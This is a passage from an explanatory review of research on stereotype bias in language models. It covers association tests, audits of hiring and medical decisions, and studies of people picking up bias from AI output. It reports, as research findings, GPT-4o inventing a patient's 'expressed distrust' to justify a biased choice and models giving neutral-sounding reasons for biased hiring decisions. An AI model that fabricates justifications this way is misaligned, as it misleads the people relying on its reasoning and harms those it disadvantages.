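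Jia and colleagues found a smaller difference on their medical topics, where DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.32 and its standard model 0.47. They describe this in their abstract as no significant reduction. They also found that the reasoning model sometimes justified a biased decision with a plausible medical argument, for example that a group of patients had been less compliant in the past.

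### Is the model just doing as it is told?

The word test gives a model no neutral option. The prompt requires one of two names after every word and often forbids any other text, so a model that follows instructions has to link "wedding" with one of the names. A high score may show mainly that the model follows instructions and has learned which words people usually group together.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem by giving the test to people. Straattaal is Dutch street slang with many words from migrants' languages, such as "doekoe" (money), from the Surinamese language Sranan. Forty Dutch speakers matched slang words and their standard Dutch equivalents with one of two names, only one of which was typical of people with a migration background.

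People's average score was 0.84, and in 100 of 160 tests they made the stereotyped choice for every word. Oldenhof and colleagues think that people noticed the two kinds of word and sorted them accordingly, without considering each word separately, which would be deliberate reasoning rather than an automatic association. The researchers conclude that, in people, the task is mostly an indirect way of asking for explicit opinions.

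They also tested seven models with a longer list of words, using little or no reasoning:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 |

Knowledge of the slang probably explains part of this. A model can't link "doekoe" with migrants' children unless it has learned who tends to use the word, and the two leading models may score high partly because they know more Dutch slang. When Oldenhof and colleagues counted only the words that each model could paraphrase correctly, the scores fell slightly but the pattern remained.

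Following instructions explains why a model makes a choice at all, but not why it assigns the wedding words to Julia. A model with no association between women and weddings could follow the instructions just as well by assigning those words to Ben. The objection therefore weakens claims about the strength of a model's associations more than claims that they exist.

The choice of prompts also affects how large a bias appears. In a statistics blog post, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica argues that Bai and colleagues' result should surprise nobody. Post-training adjusts a model's answers to the kinds of prompt that developers thought of, and there are always others. Since researchers have no agreed way of sampling prompts, they can easily find some that produce a large effect. She recommends asking how often people would use a prompt like the one in the test, and few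 users ask a chatbot to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each of 14 words.

Developers have since replaced most or all of the models in these studies. Those that Bai and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and even GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are about a year old. But the results don't suggest that the associations were fading as models improved. On the word test, the larger models in Bai and colleagues' study mostly scored higher than the small ones, and the two leading models in the Dutch study scored highest. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" in English and Spanish, although they showed no bias when asked directly.

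### Does "implicit" mean anything for a model?

People can usually choose their answers on a questionnaire, but they can't easily control how fast they sort words. A model, however, produces opinions and word pairings by the same process, with the same weights. This is another reason to doubt, as Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan do, that the distinction between implicit and explicit bias applies to models.

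The Dutch study gives their view some support. IAT scores correlated with ratings of who uses Straattaal at only 0.19 among people, while scores on the word test correlated with the same ratings at 0.58 among models. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that, in models, both tests may draw on the same learned associations. The correlation for models is imprecise because it comes from only seven models, each tested with different instructions about whose point of view to take.

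Direct and indirect tests of models often give different results. GPT-4 did well on the older benchmarks but badly on the word association test. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), models with more parameters and training data showed less explicit bias but more implicit bias, and post-training mainly reduced explicit bias. In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) tested GPT-4 in five languages and found that age produced the least bias on direct questions and the most on the word association test.

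These gaps are real, but they can be explained without assuming that the model has two kinds of attitude. Developers train models to answer recognisable questions about race and gender fairly, and a list of words to sort doesn't look much like one. The gap may exist only because that training doesn't carry over to word sorting. If so, developers could close the gap on the word test by training on similar prompts, and the model's other behaviour might stay the same.

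The word test isn't always very indirect either. Some prompts ask the model to write "black" or "white" after words like "awful", and anyone who read them would see at once what the researcher was testing. *Could you be wrong* explains that researchers call the resulting bias implicit partly because the model outputs only the pairing. But the model does so because the prompt asks for nothing else.

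Bai and colleagues use "implicit" to mean "indirectly measured" and make no claim about whether a model is conscious of anything. They called the test result "LLM Implicit Bias" in their 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, and "word association bias" in the published paper. The newer name is better because it describes what the test measures. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) also uses association tests to study a model's behaviour without assuming that it has anything like a human subconscious. Lee and Lai come closest to testing for an automatic process, but they write only of "implicit bias-like" patterns.

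Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing a model's score with a person's IAT score. The model's score counts choices while the person's measures a difference in speed, and nobody knows how to convert between them. They don't quite follow their own advice, since they also write that people link "black" with negative words less extremely than GPT-4 does. To support that claim, they would have to give people the same task. The Dutch speakers who took it scored about as high as the most biased models.

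## Do association scores predict how a model treats people in use?

A high association score is a useful warning only if models with high scores also treat people worse when screening applications, advising patients or writing stories. Computer scientists first looked for this link in word embeddings, which developers built into other programs before chatbots became common.

### Embeddings and the programs that use them

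In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) distinguished intrinsic bias from application bias. Researchers measure intrinsic bias inside an embedding, for example with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Application bias is a difference in how well a finished program works for different groups. A survey had found that a third of research papers on bias in language technology were about embeddings. Many researchers tried to reduce intrinsic bias, hoping to make applications fairer, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had checked whether this worked.

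They tested two kinds of program. The first works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a program that links farmers with men may pick the nurse. The second detects hate speech on Twitter, and it could miss more of the abuse aimed at one group than at another.

For each program, they trained an embedding, calculated its WEAT score, built the program on top of it and measured how much the program's accuracy differed between groups. They then repeated the measurements with versions of the embedding that were more biased or less biased, which they made either by removing some sentences from the training text, such as ones that put "she" near "housekeeper", or by moving words closer together or further apart in the finished embedding. They used two types of embedding, word2vec and fastText, and repeated the hate speech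 experiments in Spanish.

Across hundreds of trained models, the gap in accuracy did not reliably rise and fall with the WEAT score, as it should have if the score predicted application bias. The clearest link was a moderate positive correlation for the pronoun program with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. For English hate speech, moving words produced a moderate positive correlation on one measure of accuracy, while removing sentences produced a moderate negative one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to stop using WEAT scores to judge whether they had made a system fairer.

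### When the two tests measure different things

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the tests had missed a real link. One standard WEAT list compares maths with the arts, while the pronoun sentences are about jobs such as physician and secretary. Suppose a program's errors correlate at 0.9 with its associations about jobs, but its job associations correlate at only 0.1 with its associations about school subjects. If the school-subject associations have no other connection with the errors, a test of them will correlate with the errors at 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A researcher who saw only that result could easily conclude that the program's associations are unrelated to its errors.

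Katô and Miyao therefore took their word lists from the data used to test each program. They used these lists both to make the embeddings more or less biased and to calculate the WEAT scores:

| Words in the WEAT | Correlation with gender bias in the pronoun program | Correlation with gender bias in hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the program | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

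With matched words, the link between association scores and the pronoun program's behaviour was very strong. Katô and Miyao also changed the associations themselves, and the program's behaviour changed too, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation between people's test scores and their behaviour. When psychologists tried this with people, behaviour hardly changed.

Matching did not help much with hate speech, for either gender or racial bias. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the program has to judge more than single words. The pronoun program has to connect "he" or "she" with a job, which is almost what the matched WEAT measures, so the strong correlation may not extend to tasks that are less like the test. Even the pronoun program was not fair when the embedding had a WEAT score of 0, because an accuracy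 gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 remained.

These experiments used small programs much simpler than a chatbot, but the problem has continued with newer models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that intrinsic tests can give conflicting results, and that a model's score can change while its behaviour stays the same.

### Trick tests and realistic use

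Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined this question for chatbots in *Bias in Language Models*. They use the term "trick test" for a test that researchers contrived to bring out bias and that doesn't resemble anything users do. For example, a popular benchmark asks whether a girl or a boy is bad at maths, with almost no information about either. Few users would ask this, but Google and Anthropic both used the benchmark to test their models. Lum and colleagues prefer tests based on realistic use, in which biased output could plausibly hurt someone.

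To see whether the two kinds of test agree, they gave both to seven models. In one trick test, the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. In another, they checked whether a male or a female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". For the realistic tests, the models wrote:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a particular job;
- a profile of an imaginary customer with that job, of the kind that product designers use;
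- a short text about someone with that job for a person learning English.

They used 40 jobs, half of them done mostly by women and half mostly by men, and generated each text at least 30 times per job. They then calculated three scores, each averaged over the jobs:

neutrality = |share about men − share about women|

skew = share about men − share about women

stereotype = share that fits the stereotype − share that goes against it

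The three scores can give quite different impressions of the same model, as some imaginary examples show:

| Imaginary model | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every nurse a woman and every builder a man | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes everyone a man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes half the people in each job women | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the models were different sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased on all three scores in the trick tests, but in only two of the nine comparisons in the realistic tests (three tasks with three scores each). Picking a size at random would identify the least biased one in three of the nine comparisons on average. Four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar pattern.

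Nine comparisons of the same three models are not much evidence, so a modest link could still exist. The realistic tests also largely disagreed with each other, which is harder to blame on the artificiality of trick tests. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write lopsided English exercises. Lum and colleagues conclude that developers need a separate test for each use. They acknowledge that they wrote their own prompts rather than sampling them from real users.

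### Surgeons and résumés

Morehouse and colleagues offer a framework called EcoLevels for choosing between tests and interpreting results that seem to conflict. They begin with a researcher who wants to know whether a language model could affect the gap between men and women in hiring. She finds one study in which models consistently pair men's names with jobs such as surgeon and women's names with jobs such as nurse, and another in which a model gives equally good résumés the same scores whether they come from men or women.

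EcoLevels sorts tests into three levels. Association tests measure links between words or ideas without giving the model any further task, as when it pairs "surgeon" with "John". Decision tests give the model a defined but artificial choice, such as which of two pupils is bad at maths. Tests of naturalistic output give it a task that users ask for in practice, such as writing a cover letter or rating a résumé. Researchers should choose the level and the test that most closely resemble the task they care about. Psychologists call this resemblance ecological validity.

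Morehouse and colleagues list 24 tests of gender bias. Twelve are at the right level for finding out whether models link jobs with gender, and the LLM Word Association Test is one of the two they would use first. Only seven are at the right level for finding out whether models could put some applicants at a disadvantage, and the best of these use interview answers, cover letters or résumés. The researcher should therefore rely on the résumé study for the second question, although association tests aren't inferior in general and are suited to the first.

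Both studies can then be right. When the model pairs names with jobs, the only information it has about John is his name, so its answer depends mostly on its associations. A résumé also includes qualifications and experience, which may determine the score regardless of the name. Morehouse and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers have trained their models to be fair in tasks such as hiring. Researchers could test this by giving the same résumés to a model before and after post-training.

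The EcoLevels framework also predicts that tests at the same level will agree with each other more than tests at different levels. Lum and colleagues' earlier results give this little support, since their realistic tests hardly agreed with each other. The framework is probably more useful for choosing a test than for predicting its result.

### Choices between patients

Jia and colleagues measured associations and decisions in the same ten models, using 50 versions of each prompt on 24 medical topics in six categories. In one decision, the model wrote short profiles of a white and a black patient, then chose which was more likely to be "adherent" (to follow medical advice) and which "resistant". GPT-4o chose the black patient as the resistant one and justified this by saying he had "expressed distrust", a detail it had made up.

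Overall, about 66% of the models' choices went against the marginalised group, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. That is a bias of 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below the average association score of 0.38. But the two tests often found bias in different places:

| Category | Association score | Decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Religion | 0.18 | 0.40 |

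Socioeconomic status had the second-highest association score of the six categories but the lowest decision score. Religion had the highest decision score. A hospital that used association scores to decide where to look for discrimination would have checked for bias about wealth and might have overlooked religion. Jia and colleagues suggest that post-training has taught models to put medical need before money, but that models treat religious requests, such as special diets, as complications.

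They also tested whether a model's associations predicted its individual choices. The main results come from DeepSeek-Chat, and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. In one pair of prompts, the model first assigned words such as "leader" and "timid" to Jeffery or Anna. It then decided which of two surgeons with those names should take the "confident" role in an operation and which should take the "submissive" one.

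As with gender, the odds ratios for race (0.166) and healthcare (0.087) were below 1, so higher association scores went with fewer discriminatory choices, contrary to the abstract. A coding mistake could explain the contradiction. If the analysis swapped the labels for stereotyped and counter-stereotyped choices, the correct odds ratio for gender would be 1/0.055, or about 18, and the abstract would be right. Jia and colleagues made their analysis code public, so someone could check. Until then, the study is evidence that the two tests are related, but not that stronger associations lead to more discrimination.

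These decisions also differ from medical practice. Choosing which patient is more likely to be "adherent" doesn't decide anyone's treatment, so the task is rather like a second association test. In a more realistic test, Jia and colleagues changed the demographic labels in real, anonymised case reports and found a "bias rate" of 90% in GPT-4o's recommendations. This result is more worrying than the word pairings, but they found it without using an association score.

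They also found that instructing GPT-4o to be fair reduced its association scores by 0.26 on average. But they tried this on the word test, so the result doesn't show whether the instruction would also make the model's decisions fairer.

### Testing the decisions directly

Researchers can skip the association test and measure a model's decisions directly. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names to suggest a black or white, male or female applicant. The models then decided whether to offer an interview, under prompts that told them not to discriminate.

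With simple prompts, the models showed very little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. These gaps always favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men.

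GPT-4o's score on Jia and colleagues' word test would have led an employer to expect discrimination against black applicants. The model scored 0.997 out of a possible 1 for linking black patients with "non-compliant" and white patients with "compliant". But in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, the models, including GPT-4o, favoured black applicants. The comparison is imperfect because the word test was about medicine, and the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

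Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem either, because the models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions. Removing names didn't solve it, because the models still became biased when a résumé mentioned an alumni group from a historically black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or from a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in Singapore with 18 models and 4,100 résumés. They found that models could infer ethnicity from an applicant's languages alone, and that hobbies helped them infer gender.

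Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it reads. They found a direction in these numbers along which texts about black and white people differed on average, and another for women and men. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint:

new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose, for example, that texts about white people average 3 along this direction and texts about black people average 1. The change moves every résumé to the midpoint, 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. In the experiment, the change reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5% in every case, and usually to less than 1%. This shows that the models' information about race and gender affected their decisions, but not that a link between "black" and "unpleasant" did. Such a link would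 hardly explain a preference for black applicants.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a much larger audit that tested medical decisions directly. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for others, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Income therefore affected the models' recommendations, even though socioeconomic status had the lowest decision score in Jia and colleagues' study.

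A direct audit is reliable only for the use it tests. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes that audits of how models allocate resources have produced contradictory results, even for the same models. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, adding a paragraph about company culture made a seemingly fair model biased, which shows one way such contradictions can arise.

### Why researchers need proxies less for models than for people

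Research on people also finds that a test predicts behaviour best when it is as general or as specific as that behaviour. Psychologists have known this since the 1970s and call it the correspondence principle. Morehouse and colleagues cite a study of reactions to a case of workplace discrimination over black hairstyles, in which people's implicit attitudes towards Afrocentric hair predicted their reactions better than their general attitudes towards black people did. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) also predicted behaviour much better in the samples with the best-matched methods.

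Psychologists had a good reason to want a proxy, however, because they can seldom watch one person make the same decision many times. A manager who receives the same application twice under different names will probably notice, and she has only so many jobs to fill. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of the previous application, so a researcher can submit it thousands of times. The standard error of the difference in interview rates between two groups is roughly:

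standard error = √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the interview rate and n is the number of applications from each group. Suppose half of all applicants get an interview. With 20 applications from each group, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so a gap of 12 points could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 from each group, it is 0.7 points, and the same gap would be unmistakable. The formula treats the applications as independent, so a real audit would also need varied résumés and prompts, rather than many copies of the same one.

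Morehouse and colleagues reply that nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, and that realistic prompts cost more because they are longer. They think association tests can help researchers predict where bias will appear. This is a sensible goal for a company such as OpenAI, but such predictions have been poor so far. The trick tests did no better than chance at finding the least biased model, and the medical association scores were low for religion, where decisions were most biased.

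An employer that uses a model for only one purpose needs such predictions less. To find out whether its screening tool would reject 80-year-old Margaret because of her age, it can submit her application and many others with different ages, with the same prompt it uses for real applicants. It can repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

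## Do people pick up stereotypes from AI, and whom does this hurt?

An audit of a screening tool shows what the tool recommends, but a person usually makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. A biased recommendation to reject Margaret harms her only if the recruiter follows it. But if the recruiter comes to share the bias, he may also apply it in decisions he makes without AI.

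The claim that AI output changes what people believe or do is easy to confuse with the claim that it hurts the people it portrays, but each needs its own evidence. A picture can change a viewer's beliefs without upsetting anyone, and it can also upset a viewer whose beliefs stay the same.

### Following biased advice

Wilson and colleagues had 528 Americans choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI system. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three men to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided him had to pick two men from one racial group and one from the other.

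The researchers scripted the recommendations. The moderately biased ones copied the preferences that they had measured in three real language models, or reversed them. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner:

| Advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant picked more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
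| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Entirely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately pro-minority | 26% | 25% |
| Entirely pro-minority | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice from the AI almost exactly, whichever group it favored, and resisted extremely biased advice only a little. Even those who rated the advice as poor were about 45 points less likely to prefer white candidates when the AI recommended only minority candidates for these jobs.

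Neither participants' scores on an Implicit Association Test (IAT) about race and status nor their stated beliefs helped predict their choices. Taking the IAT before reading the résumés seemed to make choices about 13 points less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Participants in the experiment probably followed the AI's advice more readily than people usually would. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice, and nobody had to work with the person they chose. Wilson and colleagues also had to discard about a third of the rounds, partly because of an error in how often the simulated AI recommended each group. The round without advice always came first, so they could not see what people chose after the advice stopped. This matters because a recruiter who has learned a tool's bias, rather than merely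 followed its advice, may keep discriminating after his employer fixes the tool.

The group harmed can also change with the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 language models with matched pairs of résumés and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed across model generations. Recruiters who follow the tool's suggestions could therefore start to disadvantage a different group after an upgrade, without changing their own views.

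### Learning the bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people learn a bias from AI, starting with a task unrelated to social groups. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. After training on these 5,000 responses, an image-recognition network answered "sad" 65% of the time.

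New participants then did the task alongside the network. They gave their own answer before seeing the network's, so they could not copy it. They had answered "sad" 50% of the time on their own, but this rose to 61% by the last of six blocks. Another group saw answers from people instead of the network, and their judgements hardly changed.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. Suppose the answers were random except that 53% of them were "sad". The faces wouldn't help predict the answers, so the best strategy would be to answer "sad" every time, which would be right 53% of the time. A network that Glickman and Sharot trained on such labels did this. When they trained one on accurate labels with the same three-point bias, it reproduced the bias without enlarging it. A system that always gives the most likely answer can therefore turn a slight human bias into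 a much larger one.

People's opinion of AI also affected how biased they became. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from another person, participants still became more biased, but only reached 55%. In a separate experiment with moving dots, people thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

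Glickman and Sharot then tested a real stereotype by asking Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for headshots of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, although men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers in the United States. In an experiment, 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. The faces were those of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. Participants then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and did the task again.

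Participants picked the white man 32% of the time before they saw the pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell from 28% to 27%. The standardised difference between the groups was 0.46, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 to 13 percentage points, so the effect could be trivial or fairly large. Participants knew the pictures showed AI-generated financial managers, and some may have taken them as a hint about the answer. Glickman and Sharot measured the change straight away and say they don't know how long it lasts.

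### Unfamiliar jobs and familiar ones

Image search results can teach people about groups in the same way that AI-generated images can. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with greater gender inequality (a standardised effect of 0.47, and 0.50 when they repeated the search in 52 countries).

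They then showed 130 Americans search results for four little-known jobs: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). Some pages showed nine men for every woman, as in the least equal countries, and others equal numbers of each. Participants then chose whether to hire a man or a woman for each job. The published statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39% of the time after seeing the male-dominated pages and 64% after the balanced ones.

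The 25-point gap is large, but the male-dominated pages did not clearly cause it. Participants assumed from the start that people in these jobs were men. The balanced pages changed that assumption, while the male-dominated pages left it roughly the same. In a second experiment with 137 people, male-dominated pages did strengthen the assumption, but pages with 70% women weakened it about three times as much.

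The effects were probably this large because participants knew so little about the jobs. Under the Rule of Succession, someone who knows nothing about perukers starts with an estimate that 50% are men. If she sees ten pictures, nine of them of men, her estimate rises by 33 points to 10/12, or 83%. If she has met 100 nurses, 12 of them men, her estimate for nurses is 13/102, or 13%. Ten pictures of nurses, nine of them of men, would raise it by only seven points, to 22/112, or 20%. *Representativeness and face-ism* describes a 2015 experiment by Kay in which image results shifted people's estimates of how many women and men do various jobs by about 7%.

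*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) also found a small average effect for better-known jobs. In a preregistered experiment, 423 Americans searched Google for descriptions of 22 jobs. One group looked for images and another for news text, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone rated how strongly they associated each job with women or men, from −1 (women) to 1 (men). The image group's associations were on average 0.06 stronger than either other group's, but the effect was much larger for some jobs. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. The text group did not differ from the control group, presumably because text can describe a job without mentioning anyone's sex.

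This experiment is also the only one of these that checked for a later effect. Participants took an IAT about men, women, science and the liberal arts immediately after searching. The image group's average D score was 0.11 higher than the control group's, but not significantly higher than the text group's. Three days later, only the image group still had significantly higher scores than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call the IAT results suggestive, because the scores were less stable across their studies than people's stated beliefs. A three-day effect would also be surprising, since all nine methods that Lai and colleagues tried for *lowering* race bias on the IAT had stopped working within days. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

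The same group later studied age in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025). In their experiment, 459 people searched for images of jobs and then estimated the average age of people who do them. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years younger than the control group, and those who uploaded a man guessed 0.64 years older. But participants chose their own pictures, so those who already thought of a job as young and female may have been more likely to pick a young woman. The main finding about hiring is a correlation within the control group, whose members recommended younger hires for jobs they associated with women, so it shows a bias people already had rather than an effect of searching.

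The 2025 paper also identifies a way a model can hurt someone without changing anyone's beliefs. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for applicants with women's or men's names. For the same jobs, it made the women on average 1.6 years younger than the men, with 0.9 years less experience. A woman who used such a draft without correcting it would undersell herself.

### Which errors hurt, and whom

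Researchers often assume that stereotyped output is harmful without checking how it affects people. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on photo search in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*. When someone searches the photos on her phone for "oven", the software may wrongly return a picture that shows a woman and no oven. Such a mistake can reinforce a stereotype (returning a woman for "oven"), violate one (returning a man for "oven") or be unrelated to any (returning a woman for "bowl").

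The researchers first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects Americans stereotypically associate with women or men. More than half of those asked about an object chose the same sex for only 13 objects, including handbags for women and trucks for men. Nobody chose either sex for 18 objects. These included keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated a program's tendency to detect keyboards in pictures of men as a stereotype.

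People who agreed that an object was stereotyped often had different reasons. Some linked cats with women because of the phrase "cat lady", others because men call women "kitten", and others because they thought women prefer cats to dogs. When people explained why a stereotype was harmful, 40% of their reasons were about what people are not supposed to do, such as a man cooking dinner. 26% were about what people are expected to do, and 13% were about an unflattering trait. When asked which sex a stereotype harmed, women answered "women" 79% of the time and men did so 67% of the time.

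Wang and colleagues then randomly assigned 600 people to see one of the three kinds of error. Each person saw a page of eight search results, five of them correct and three wrong. Afterwards the researchers looked for changes in:

- **beliefs**, such as who uses ovens, who runs the home, and how warm and competent women are;
- **attitudes**, such as admiration, pity or envy towards women, and agreement with patronising statements about them;
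- **behaviour**, which meant choosing tags and writing captions for new pictures of women and men.

The researchers had expected stereotyped errors to change all three measures, but found no significant difference on any of them. The behaviour was well chosen, because online workers like these participants often label the pictures that developers use for training. If stereotyped errors had changed the labels, the next model could have learned an earlier model's mistakes.

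This result is compatible with the study of perukers. Participants already knew the stereotype about women and ovens, so three more examples could teach them little. The page also marked every wrong result "Not in image", which showed people that the software had made a mistake. A known error is evidence only about the software, unlike a picture of a man in a wig shop, which looks like evidence about wig-makers. Wang and colleagues suspect that any effect on beliefs builds up slowly from many sources, in which case a single survey would miss it.

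Felt harm was a different matter. In one experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found various errors, from 0 to 9. In another, 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the errors made them feel. The table shows how much worse people rated errors that reinforced a stereotype:

| Comparison | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing or neutral, 100 people | +1.06 | +0.18, not significant |
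| Reinforcing or violating, 100 people | +0.73 | −0.16, not significant |
| Reinforcing or neutral, 300 people | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Reinforcing or violating, 300 people | +0.25 | −0.34 |

In both experiments, women found errors that matched a stereotype more harmful than other errors. Men in the larger experiment were most bothered by errors that *violated* a stereotype. Much of this pattern among men came from errors about things people wear. Both sexes, but especially men, reacted more strongly when the software wrongly detected lipstick on a man than on a woman. For other objects, such as trucks and wine glasses, men rated the two kinds of error about equally.

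These differences are modest on a ten-point scale. The researchers also asked directly about harm, so some participants may have reported what they thought they should object to. Even so, the pattern for women appeared with two sets of objects and two ways of asking. The studies covered only gender, and stereotyped errors about race or age could have quite different effects.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can't simply remove whatever upsets people most. They suggest that men's discomfort at lipstick on a man may come from a feeling that manhood is easily lost, or from hostility to transgender people, and they would give it less weight for that reason. Deciding whose distress should count takes a moral argument as well as ratings of who is upset.

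### When a model retells a story

AI can also affect stereotypes by changing what people tell each other. When someone asks a chatbot to summarise an article and sends the summary to a friend, the chatbot becomes a link in a transmission chain. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran five preregistered experiments in which they gave ChatGPT-3 the kinds of material that psychologists had used with people. Its retellings kept more of the information that fitted gender stereotypes than of the information that went against them. They also favoured negative, social or threat-related content, as people's retellings do.

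*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, takes this as evidence about people. Models learn from human writing, so if they have the same preferences as laboratory participants, those preferences probably exist outside the laboratory too.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured only how much of the original survived. In the human chains about office workers, much of the bias came from details that participants wrongly remembered, which a count of surviving details would miss. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* examined new material and found that people invented more than ChatGPT did. A model might therefore drop details that contradict a stereotype as readily as a person does, but add fewer false details that support it.

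In the mathematical model of chains, biased links can shift the beliefs of people who have no bias of their own. Suppose that people's prior for the stereotype is 0.5, meaning they lean neither way, and that 20% of remarks are noise. A chain made up only of such people settles at a probability of 0.5. If every second link is instead a language model with a prior of 0.9, the probability that a person in the chain holds the stereotype settles at about 0.63. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a language model handles information as the idealised learners do. But the example shows that a language model could shift the beliefs of people who never use it, if they hear from people who do.

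The size of this effect is unknown. ChatGPT-3 is long out of date, and post-training has moved some newer models away from the human pattern, as in the stories with hardly any female animals. A better test would mix people and current models in the same chain.

Models can also pass a bias to other models when developers train new ones on text or pictures that older ones produced. Results from Glickman and Sharot's network suggest that a small bias could grow with each new model if the data are noisy. Their main experiment covered only one cycle, from people to a network and back to people. The next step would be to train a second network on the answers of people whom the first had influenced.

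### Do small effects on millions of people add up?

As far as anyone knows, most of these effects are small or short-lived, so the case for concern relies heavily on how many people use AI. Glickman and Sharot argue that even temporary effects could matter at that scale. They put Stable Diffusion's users at about ten million, and Guilbeault and colleagues wrote in 2025 that more than 400 million people used ChatGPT every week.

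A popular model reaches many people, and it also gives them all pictures or advice that lean in the same direction. Its errors therefore don't cancel out the way the chance preferences of the players in Toma City would.

But how much scale matters depends on how long the effect lasts. Suppose a set of pictures shifts someone's guesses by six points, and half of the remaining shift fades each day. If she sees such pictures daily, the shifts build up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ..., or 12 points just after each viewing. If she sees them once a month, each shift is almost gone within a week. And if the shift fades within an hour, few of the millions of users will make a decision about anyone while it lasts. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closest to the truth. Apart from the IAT three days after the image searches, the experiments measured people's reactions during or soon after a single session.

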